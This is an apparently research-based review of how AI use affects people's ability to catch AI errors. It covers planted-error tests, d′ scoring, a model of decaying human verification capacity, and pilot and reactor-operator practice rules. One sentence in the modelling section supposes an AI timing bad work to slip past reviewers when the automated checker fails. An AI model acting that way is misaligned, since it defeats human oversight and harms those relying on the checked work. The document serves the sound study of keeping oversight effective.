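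There is a longer record of chess players training with machines and competing without them. Yao cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. On the practice account, we would expect better results from chess computers than from coding assistants, because a chess computer gives its user an opponent to practise against, while a coding assistant can do the exercise itself.

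Customer support provides a case closer to generative AI. According to Riva and colleagues, a company gave 5,172 support agents an AI assistant in stages, and the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. Yao reports that during outages of the assistant, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

Outages of the AI assistant are useful because the agents didn't choose when they happened, so a good or bad day at work is unlikely to explain the result. But the agents had also gained experience since they started using the assistant, and some would have become faster without it.

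## Do people who use AI still catch its errors?

Most of those field records show how well people did a job themselves, such as finding growths in a patient's bowel. Checking an AI's work is a different job, because the person has to decide whether to accept an existing answer.

People can accept a wrong answer from an AI because they didn't check it, or because they checked it and couldn't tell it was wrong. The result looks the same either way, but more time or a stronger reason to care may help people who don't check, while people who can't recognize the error need training.

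### Testing for each failure

Researchers can measure how often people check an AI's work by planting errors in ordinary tasks without mentioning them. Researchers who want to know whether people are able to spot errors have to warn them that there may be one, give them enough time and reward them for getting it right.

Suppose an accountant catches 30% of planted errors in her routine work and 80% when she knows to look for them. In routine work, then, she misses 50% that she could have caught and 20% that she couldn't. A year later she still catches 30% in routine work, but only 40% when she knows to look. A researcher who tested only routine work would see no change, even though the accountant now catches half as many errors when she knows to look.

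Both tests need to include correct work too, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends counting false alarms as well as misses for this reason.

### Following wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

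A chatbot based on GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, which people could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short explanation in both cases.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The 238 people who could use it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct, a gain of 25 percentage points. When its answer was wrong, they got 31.5% right, a loss of 14 points (which Shaw and Nave round to 15). They opened the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 80% of the time. They also rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without the chatbot, although about half of its answers were wrong.

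Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and "cognitive offloading" for cases in which people keep thinking about the task. They didn't measure scrutiny directly. They counted as surrender every case in which someone consulted the chatbot, got a wrong answer and followed it, so their count is probably too high. Many people would have arrived at the tempting wrong answer on their own, since those without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Others may have thought about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

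The drop in accuracy gives a better idea of the harm. If the chatbot affected answers only when people opened it, the whole 14.3-point drop came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which they did. So for every 100 times people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they lost about 27 right answers (14.3 / 0.528), far fewer than the 80 wrong answers they accepted.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They got fewer puzzles right than people with no time limit, but they followed wrong advice about as often (72% of the time, compared with 75%).

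Payment and feedback made a bigger difference. In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people without payment or feedback rejected 20%. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%. They could evidently tell some right answers from wrong ones, and did so more when they had a reason to, because general suspicion of the chatbot would have made them reject more of its right answers too. Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only together, so we don't know which mattered more.

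Everyone in this experiment also did one puzzle, at a random point, without the chatbot. The table shows the share of right answers.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback helped at least as much when people worked without the chatbot as when the chatbot was wrong. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered scores by 11.7 points without payment and feedback and by 18.7 points with them, and the difference between these drops could easily be chance. People seem to have tried harder at everything rather than becoming especially good at resisting the AI. Even with payment and feedback, people working alone got more than a third of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed wrong advice could not have done better by checking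 it.

These effects were all measured while people had AI, so they don't show that using it reduced anyone's ability. Shaw and Nave's data allow a rough comparison of unaided performance. People who had the chatbot for all but one puzzle got that puzzle right 46.9% of the time in the second experiment (among those with no time limit) and 42.4% of the time in the third (among those without payment or feedback). People in the first experiment who never had the chatbot got 45.8% right. The groups came from different places, and some people did the unaided puzzle before they had used the chatbot, but there is no sign that a few minutes with it made people worse at the puzzles.

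### When is it reasonable not to check?

Checking takes time, and most checks of a good AI find nothing. A check is worth making if it saves more than it costs:

(chance that the AI is wrong) × (chance that the check finds the error) × (cost of the error) > cost of the check

Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and a five-minute check catches four out of five errors. If an error takes an hour to fix later, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes on average, which is less than the five minutes it takes, so it is sensible to accept the answer without checking. If the error would take ten hours to fix, a check saves 24 minutes on average and is well worth making.

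The table shows how costly an error has to be, in minutes, before a five-minute check pays for itself.

| AI is right | Person finds 80% of errors | Person finds 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 12.5 | 25 |
| 95% of the time | 125 | 250 |
| 99% of the time | 625 | 1,250 |

As the AI improves, people have good reason to check less, even if they are as good at finding errors as ever. The last column also shows how the two failures are connected, since someone who has become worse at finding errors gains less from each check and so has less reason to check.

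The calculation assumes that the person who saves the five minutes also suffers the consequences of the error, but often someone else does. A programmer who approves faulty code may have left the company by the time customers lose their data.

Shaw and Nave's participants didn't know that the chatbot would be wrong about half the time. Those who received no payment or feedback also lost nothing by accepting a wrong answer, so it was arguably reasonable for them to defer.

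Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out reasonable deference by choosing questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 3% of the time.

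Financial incentives helped only a little. In a later experiment, some people won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, with a reminder before each question. They declined 41% of the time without AI and 8% with it. The results were similar when the advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

Whether a decision is sensible depends on what people know when they make it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly because the advice was usually wrong, but those people had no way of knowing that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. Someone who thinks the advice is more likely right than wrong should answer, even with 10 cents at stake.

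The confidence ratings are more worrying. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with nothing at stake rated theirs at an average of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The higher rating would be reasonable if the AI were usually right about such details. People who feel that sure will rarely see a reason to check, and most people in this experiment could check only against their memory of a film.

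### Learning with AI, then debugging without it

To test whether people can find errors, researchers have to take the AI away and ask people to look. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled any missing ones. Shen and Tamkin gave a randomly chosen half a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Both groups had instructions and web search. They knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

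Everyone took the quiz without AI. Debugging questions asked people to find and diagnose errors, code-reading questions asked what a piece of code did, and conceptual questions asked about the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin chose these three types because people need all three skills to supervise AI-written code. They left out code writing, partly because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors.

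According to Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, the developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. (The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The effect size was d = 0.74, but because the groups were small, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be slight or very large. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

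The gap in quiz scores was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors while writing the programs, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Many of the errors in the group without AI came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which the quiz also covered. That group's extra practice at debugging could explain why the gap was largest on those questions.

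The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
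| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People chose these patterns themselves, as they did in Liu's fraction experiment, so the table is a poor basis for advice. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have done so because they were lost, and those who asked only about concepts may already have understood this kind of programming. The groups are also tiny. The 86% is the average of two people's scores, so one different person could have changed it a great deal. Shen and Tamkin don't claim that the patterns caused the scores, though the idea that explanations protect learning fits the randomised trials of tutors that guide students.

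The experiment has several limits as evidence about oversight. The developers were new to Trio, so the result concerns failing to learn a skill (never-skilling) rather than losing one (deskilling). They took the quiz straight after an hour or less of work, and the gap might shrink or grow over the following months. They also earned a flat $150, so they had less reason to learn Trio than a developer who needed it for a job.

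The quiz also told people where to look for errors, so it can't show whether they would check an AI's code unprompted.

In two pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after a warning. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment service and used screen recordings to check compliance. Online experiments without such checks may underestimate the effects of AI.

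### From chat assistants to agents

Shen and Tamkin's participants used GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. They had to ask it for help and copy its code into their own files. Coding agents edit the files themselves, and Shen and Tamkin expected them to harm learning more because people have even less to do.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group produced more accurate programs in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code (d above 0.8).

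This doesn't show that the agent group would miss more errors. Some questions asked students to remember which functions their code contained, but a person checking code can normally see it. Other questions asked what would happen if a given line changed, which is closer to the reasoning needed to find a bug. The agent group was clearly worse on the other three types of question, but not on this one. When both groups had to add features without the agent, the agent group did about as well as the chatbot group, probably because it started with better code. The study also had no group that worked entirely without AI.

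Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested directly whether people catch an AI's errors. Thirty-six people who knew Python each did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden error that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions said that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code, and people could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

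In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

There were 71 usable cases with a hidden error, and people fixed it in 28. The other 43 failed at different points:

| What the person did | Cases |
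|---|---|
| Made no check beyond the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but didn't fix it | 4 |

In only six of the 43 people-and-task pairs, the person did not check at all. In the 14 pairs in the last three rows, the person made a serious attempt and fell short, which looks more like a lack of ability. The 23 cases of general checking are hard to classify. A person who reruns the supplied example may not know what else to try, or may not want to spend the time. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, and another admitted not understanding all of the code. To separate lack of ability from unwillingness, the researchers would have had to tell some people that the code contained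 an error and see how many more of them found it.

People rarely suspected they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes when they failed and 10.8 when they fixed the error, although finding and fixing an error itself takes time.

Halfway through, participants saw how their first three programs had done. They then fixed 51% of the hidden errors, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks addressed what the task required. Feedback may have helped by showing people that the AI made mistakes, as in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, though by then they also had more practice.

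A visible failure may make people more alert to later errors, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden error came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed the tests, people fixed the error in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, so the difference is only suggestive.

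The seven people who rated themselves advanced in Python fixed 57% of the hidden errors, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, but this is poor evidence that using agents is harmless, because Dissanayake and colleagues relied on self-reported experience and 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Everyone in that study used the same agent, so the study shows how people check an AI's work but not whether using AI has changed how well they check it. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with or without AI for a time, then measure how many AI errors each group could find. No experiment published in 2026 appears to have done this.

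## How can the ability to check AI work without AI be measured?

An experiment like that would need a score that counts false alarms as well as the errors people catch. It would also have to measure what people can do by themselves, because when a reviewer catches 90% of errors with an automated checker, the checker may have found most of them.

In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research propose a score for verification capacity, which they define as the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated checker. That checker might be a program that scans code for security holes or a second AI that reviews the first one's work.

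### A test with planted errors

Real errors are often too rare to test people on, so Gan and Gan suggest planting known ones. This also gives researchers the right answers, which the Polish colonoscopy study lacked because nobody knew how many growths the doctors had missed. Suppose a company uses AI to analyse its data and an automated checker to review the analyses. To find out whether its staff could manage without the checker, it could run a test like this:

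1. Name the error. "Staff can review the AI's work" is too vague to test, but "staff can spot an analysis that leaves out data it needs" is specific enough. The company also has to decide how quickly staff must find the error and what information they would still have if the checker failed.
2. Collect analyses that independent experts have confirmed are sound, and plant the error in half of them.
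3. Have the same people judge some cases with the checker and other, similar cases without it.
4. Record how often they flag sound analyses as well as faulty ones.
5. Run the checker alone on the same cases.
6. Repeat the test with new cases some months later.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives examples of defects a test could include. The researchers put eight defects into an AI's plan and notebook for a data analysis and asked 20 people to find them without AI. In one, the analysis dropped 519 of 10,500 rows because they showed no use of the Copilot assistant, which made it impossible to work out what share of people had adopted Copilot. Five were visible in the text, but people could find the other three only by comparing a claim with the evidence for it. The researchers counted a defect as found only if they could tie the finding to something the person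 had written, so a vague feeling that something was wrong didn't count.

Researchers who test AI reviewers also use planted errors, and don't always count false alarms. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the best system may have caught more errors only because it flagged more. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a fuller test of an AI that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The researchers planted 90 mistakes to see how many the AI would catch, and also had people judge whether the 316 possible mistakes it had flagged in papers were real.

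### Hits, false alarms and d′

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the same person flags. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is −1.645.

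Suppose each case looks wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Faulty cases look worse on average, but some sound cases look worse than some faulty ones, and the reviewer flags any case that looks worse than some threshold. d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average sound case and the average faulty case. If a reviewer flags 5% of sound cases, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the average sound case. If the same reviewer flags half of the faulty cases, the average faulty case is at the threshold, so d′ is also 1.645.

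Gan and Gan use these figures for an imaginary organisation whose staff catch 50.0% of errors without their checker and 91.1% with it, at a false-alarm rate of 5% both times:

- without the checker: d′ = z(50.0%) − z(5%) = 0 + 1.645 = 1.645
- with the checker: d′ = z(91.1%) − z(5%) = 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993

The next table compares four invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Faulty cases flagged | Sound cases flagged | d′ |
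|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects half of all cases at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Flags anything odd | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Flags only when fairly sure | 36% | 5% | 1.3 |

The first reviewer catches every error but is no better than the second at telling faulty work from sound work. The formula can't handle rates of exactly 100%, because z would be infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, someone who rejects everything has a corrected rate of 100.5/101 for both, which gives a d′ of 0, the same score as someone who approves everything. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to score how well people tell AI teammates from human ones.

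The last two reviewers are equally good at telling the cases apart, but one catches two and a half times as many errors because they set different thresholds for flagging a case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) points out that the best threshold depends on how likely an error is, so a reviewer should be more willing to flag a case when the checker has raised an alarm. A reviewer's hit rate can therefore change because they have become more or less suspicious, even if their ability has not changed.

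### How many cases does a test need?

With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, a measured d′ of 1.645 has a standard error of about 0.25. The 95% interval runs from about 1.15 to 2.14, so the reviewer's true hit rate, at 5% false alarms, could be anywhere from 31% to 69%. This is precise enough to tell a poor reviewer from an excellent one, but at six minutes a case, the test takes the reviewer 20 hours.

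Adding sound cases reduces the standard error more than adding faulty ones, because a false-alarm rate as low as 5% is estimated from very few false alarms. Gan and Gan calculate that using 400 sound cases instead of 100 would reduce the standard error to 0.16.

Detecting a loss of skill is harder, because both the earlier and the later score are uncertain. With 100 cases of each kind in each test, one person's d′ would have to fall by about 0.7 before the change was statistically significant. By then, someone who had caught 50% of errors would be catching about 25%. An organisation that wants earlier warning has to average over many people, which shows whether the group is getting worse but not which members are.

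### What the checker adds, and what people add

If people and the checker have independent evidence, their d′ values combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, so the squares add up:

(d′ with the checker)² = (d′ without it)² + (the checker's own d′)²

In the example, 2.993² is 8.96 and 1.645² is 2.71, so the checker contributes 6.25. The checker alone would have a d′ of 2.5 and catch about 80% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate.

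Running the checker alone shows whether the staff add anything to it. If they had caught 80% of errors with the checker instead of 91.1%, they would have done no better than the checker could have done without them. They might be accepting whatever it reports, which would be over-reliance, or noticing only the errors it also catches. Gan and Gan suggest that the staff may not be at fault, because a checker that reports only "pass" or "fail" discards information its users could have used. Testing the checker again on new work also shows whether it has got worse, for instance because the work has changed.

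### Skill as a stock that runs down

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators of automated industrial plants lose the skills they need in an emergency. When the automatic controls fail, the operator has to take over a process that is already behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than running it normally. But an operator who has spent years watching the controls has had no practice, and may in effect be a beginner again. Operators at one plant switched the process to manual on night shifts unless a manager was there, apparently to keep in practice. Bainbridge worried that the plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. The most reliable systems, which give operators the least practice, might therefore need the most spending on training. Mitchell and colleagues make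 the same argument about people who supervise AI agents.

Gan and Gan turn this idea into a model. They treat verification capacity as a stock, a little like the water in a leaking tank:

next period's capacity = surviving capacity + what new practice and training add

Capacity here is the squared d′ that people have without the checker, minus the 0.25 that untrained people would have. In the simulation, people lose 15% of this capacity each period. An organisation decides how much routine work to keep for people as practice and how much training to pay for. It knows that skills fade, and it bears the full cost of every missed error. The table shows the results for three checkers of different quality that each work for a long time and then fail.

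| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

While an AI checker works well, extra human skill would catch very few additional errors, so the organisation has little reason to pay for practice. The best AI checkers therefore leave people least able to check work without them.

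The fall in detection from 99.3% to 21.5% is a model output and hasn't been observed in a real organisation. Gan and Gan chose the costs, the rate of skill loss and the quality of the checkers for illustration. They also assume that skill fades without practice, so their model can't be evidence that AI causes people to lose skills. It does show that such a decline can happen without carelessness or short-sighted managers.

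Letting skills fade may even be the better choice overall. Over a long simulated history that includes checker failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But during those failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 23.0%. An organisation could set a rule that it must still be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever its checker fails. In the simulation, this rule raises costs by about 15% with the best checker and not at all with the other two.

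An organisation can also cope by flagging more cases. If the organisation with the best checker accepts false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, it catches 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, even though nobody has become more skilled. Someone then has to deal with four times as many false alarms, or the work has to wait.

The simulated results depend on several further assumptions:

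- People's skill adds information even while the checker works. If it mattered only during failures, a better checker would not by itself make it less valuable.
- People and the checker make mistakes independently. They may not if, for example, both rely on the same faulty reference document.
- The false-alarm rate is fixed at 5%. Below about 2.3%, a better checker can sometimes make human skill more valuable instead of less.
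- Everyone knows when the checker has failed.
- Errors are equally common whether or not the checker works.

The last of these could easily be wrong. A software update might both introduce errors and disable the checker. An AI that was trying to get bad work past its reviewers could also wait for the checker to fail. Just after a failure, the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5% of errors, so its average of 8.8% would understate how many it misses in either case.

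### Why retraining can come too late

An organisation might plan to let skills fade and retrain people if the checker breaks. Suppose it needs a capacity of 1 to meet its target, loses 10% of its remaining capacity each period, and has to wait four periods before new training starts to help. If it starts with exactly 1, its capacity in the current period and the next three is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so it falls short from the second period on.

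To have 1 left in the fourth period, after three losses of 10%, it needs a starting stock of

1 / 0.9³ = 1 / 0.729 = 1.372

or about 37% more than the target. If training took eight periods, the figure would be 1 / 0.9⁷, or about 2.1.

For the earlier test scores, this means that staff must catch about 96% of errors when the checker fails if they are still to catch 90% in the fourth period. The calculation assumes that nobody relearns the skill by checking by hand and that no new staff are already being trained. If either happens, a smaller reserve is enough. Unlike the simulation, the calculation depends only on the target, the rate of loss and the delay, not on how organisations make decisions. But nobody has measured how fast people lose the ability to check AI work, so the 10% figure is also only an illustration.

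### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots are a good comparison because they supervise reliable automation for most of a flight and must occasionally take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator.

The 16 pilots could still fly fairly well by hand and had kept most of their skill at reading instruments and steering, although only two said they ever practised flying without either the autopilot or the flight director, which shows a pilot how to move the controls.

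The pilots did worse at the thinking that goes with manual flying. All had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Without the flight computer, only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing with no significant navigation error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Most could still operate the beacon equipment, so they seem to have had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

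The researchers also ran a test very similar to a planted-error test. They secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three instruments fail. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 of them strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Five never looked at the other altimeters, which were working. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 followed them until the stall warning went off. If noticing a problem had counted as success, these pilots would have received nearly full marks, although several didn't find out what was wrong or act in time.

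Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), and suggested that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose the skill of doing it themselves. This is plausible, but the study had only 16 pilots, and a pilot who is distracted that day will make more errors even without having lost any skill. The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost because of automation.

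Other evidence suggests that manual skills need practice too. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), 57 Airbus pilots with very different amounts of practice and training flew a 45-minute approach and landing. Practice and training made a significant difference. In a later study of 126 pilots, which Gan and Gan cite, recent practice predicted how well pilots flew a manual approach better than their total flying experience did.

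### Rules that require practice

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already require a minimum amount of recent practice. *Pilot qualification*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in their type of aircraft in the past 90 days, though they may use an approved simulator. Pilots who fall short must make three more under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure.

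The rule requires pilots to have recently taken off and landed, but it doesn't specify how much of this they must do by hand, and it doesn't cover the navigation that Casner's pilots found hard. Gan and Gan report that in 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged more manual flying, but three years later government auditors found it poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew manually.

The rules for reactor operators in *Subpart F—Licenses* of the same code come closer to measuring ability. Operators at power reactors must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Those who don't must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can work alone again. Every operator also takes an operating test each year. They must practise handling a long list of failures, in a simulator if necessary, including loss of coolant every year and the malfunction of an automatic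 control system every two years.

The shift requirement alone would not guarantee much, because an operator could spend all seven shifts watching everything work. The yearly test is more informative because it shows what people can do. Practice doesn't always help. In Casner's study, the seven pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instruments did no better than the others when the instruments failed, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures each time.

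A company that relies on people to check AI work could copy all three parts of the reactor rules by requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test, and a supervised return to checking for anyone who falls below the standard. It could base the minimum on how much practice people need to keep their d′ above a target, which the reactor rules don't do.

### What d′ leaves out

A good score shows only that people can find the kinds of error someone thought to plant. In Litvak's test, seven of the 100 errors were missed by every AI system, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information from a paper. A test that planted only wrong statements would not have revealed this weakness. Similarly, Bainbridge pointed out that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, and concluded that training for extreme situations should teach operators general strategies rather than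 specific responses. For both AI and human reviewers, it would help to keep some types of error out of the training and use them only in the test.

People who take such a test, like those who took Shen and Tamkin's quiz, also don't have to choose what to check. A person supervising an agent might have to pick ten actions to examine out of a thousand, and a high d′ won't help them find an error in the other 990. Errors are much rarer in ordinary work than in a test, and Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Planting unannounced errors in everyday work would test attention as well as ability, but Bainbridge cautions against artificially making a system fail more often, because its operators would stop trusting it. The planted errors would have to be few, and someone would have to remove any that people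 missed.

Long arguments are difficult to score. A proof or research report may contain a hundred steps but get a single verdict, so a reviewer who rejects a flawed one for a bad reason is still credited with a hit. Asking people to point to the faulty step would prevent this. Splitting the argument into short pieces would make the test quicker, but it would miss contradictions between steps that are pages apart. A d′ score also leaves out how long a person took, which matters if the decision is urgent.

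Finally, d′ doesn't measure whether people know when they might be wrong. Two reviewers may both score 1.645, but if one can tell which verdicts are likely to be wrong, that reviewer can ask for a second opinion on them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) finds that a less accurate AI adviser can lead people to better decisions if its confidence is a better guide to when it is right. The same should be true of human reviewers who advise each other. Researchers can test for this ability by asking for a confidence rating with every verdict and checking whether people are less confident in the verdicts they get wrong.

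## How would one design a long field study of AI and reasoning?

A test with planted errors measures how well people can check AI work on the day of the test. To find out whether using AI changes that ability, researchers have to test people repeatedly and compare them with similar people who use AI less or differently.

Suppose a large software company wants to know how a year of AI use affects its code reviewers' reasoning. When an engineer changes a program, a colleague has to read the change and approve it or send it back. AI agents write many of these changes, and reviewers also use AI to help judge them. The five methods of the Vai research apply here: separating the effects of AI from those of whatever comes with it, observing how people use it, deriving tests from those uses, testing near and far transfer, and reporting null results.

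The closest existing study lasted three months. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 133 American patent lawyers to work with or without an AI drafting tool. In the final task, described in Park's (2026) Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, all the lawyers had to correct an AI-written patent draft full of errors, without using AI. Among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, those who had been using the tool did 0.45 standard deviations better. According to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, junior lawyers who had used the tool did no better on average, but they got more strong scores and more weak ones.

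Two attorneys scored each corrected draft from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and clarity. These scores don't show how many errors a lawyer found or how much sound text a lawyer needlessly changed, so one can't calculate d′ from the trial.

### Watch people work first

Researchers should spend the first month finding out what reviewers do with AI. Asking them is not enough, because people can misjudge how AI affects their work. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer when they used AI but thought it had made them 20% faster. Logs can show how long a reviewer had a change open and what they asked the AI. Researchers can also sit beside a few reviewers to see what isn't logged, such as questions to a chatbot on a phone.

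The logs should record how people talk to the AI as well as how often. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored in discs, first with AI help and then without. Those who often thought aloud to the AI held about 1.8 more discs per game when they later played alone (95% interval 0.7 to 2.8). Good players may just be more likely to think aloud, but message counts alone would not have shown the pattern.

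The researchers could then write down a prediction for each use, as Scribner and Cole did for letter writing.

| What the reviewer does with AI | Skill this may build | Skill this may leave idle |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether a change is safe and accepts the answer | Very little | Working out what code does |
| Asks for an explanation of unfamiliar code | Knowledge of that part of the program | Puzzling out code without help |
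| Checks code that an agent wrote | Recognising the agent's usual mistakes | Writing and debugging code |
| Directs several agents at once | Describing a task clearly and dividing it up | Reading code line by line |

Each kind of practice should improve performance on the tasks that use it, as with the two groups of Vai readers. Reviewers who mostly direct agents should become better at describing tasks, and those who mostly check code should become better at spotting an agent's mistakes. If one group does better at everything, it probably had more able people to begin with.

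### Four tests without AI

| Test | What reviewers do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Review a past change to their own company's program | The skill they use every day |
| Near task | Review a change to an unfamiliar program | Near transfer |
| Distant reasoning task | Judge whether the conclusions of short reports on medicine or public spending follow from the evidence | Far transfer |
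| Error detection | Decide which AI-written changes contain a planted error, and point to it | Verification capacity, scored with d′ |

The company should add a task at which AI users might do better, because a study that tests only for losses won't find gains. One example is writing instructions that let a colleague make a change without asking any questions. Like the Vai board game, it requires explaining something to a person who can't see what you see.

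Error detection is the best main outcome because the researchers know the right answers. Marks for a written review depend heavily on who gives them. In the patent trial, the correlation between two attorneys' scores for the same work was only 0.47 to 0.59. The researchers also need to choose the main outcome before they start, because with four independent tests and no true effects, there is a 19% chance that at least one result looks significant.

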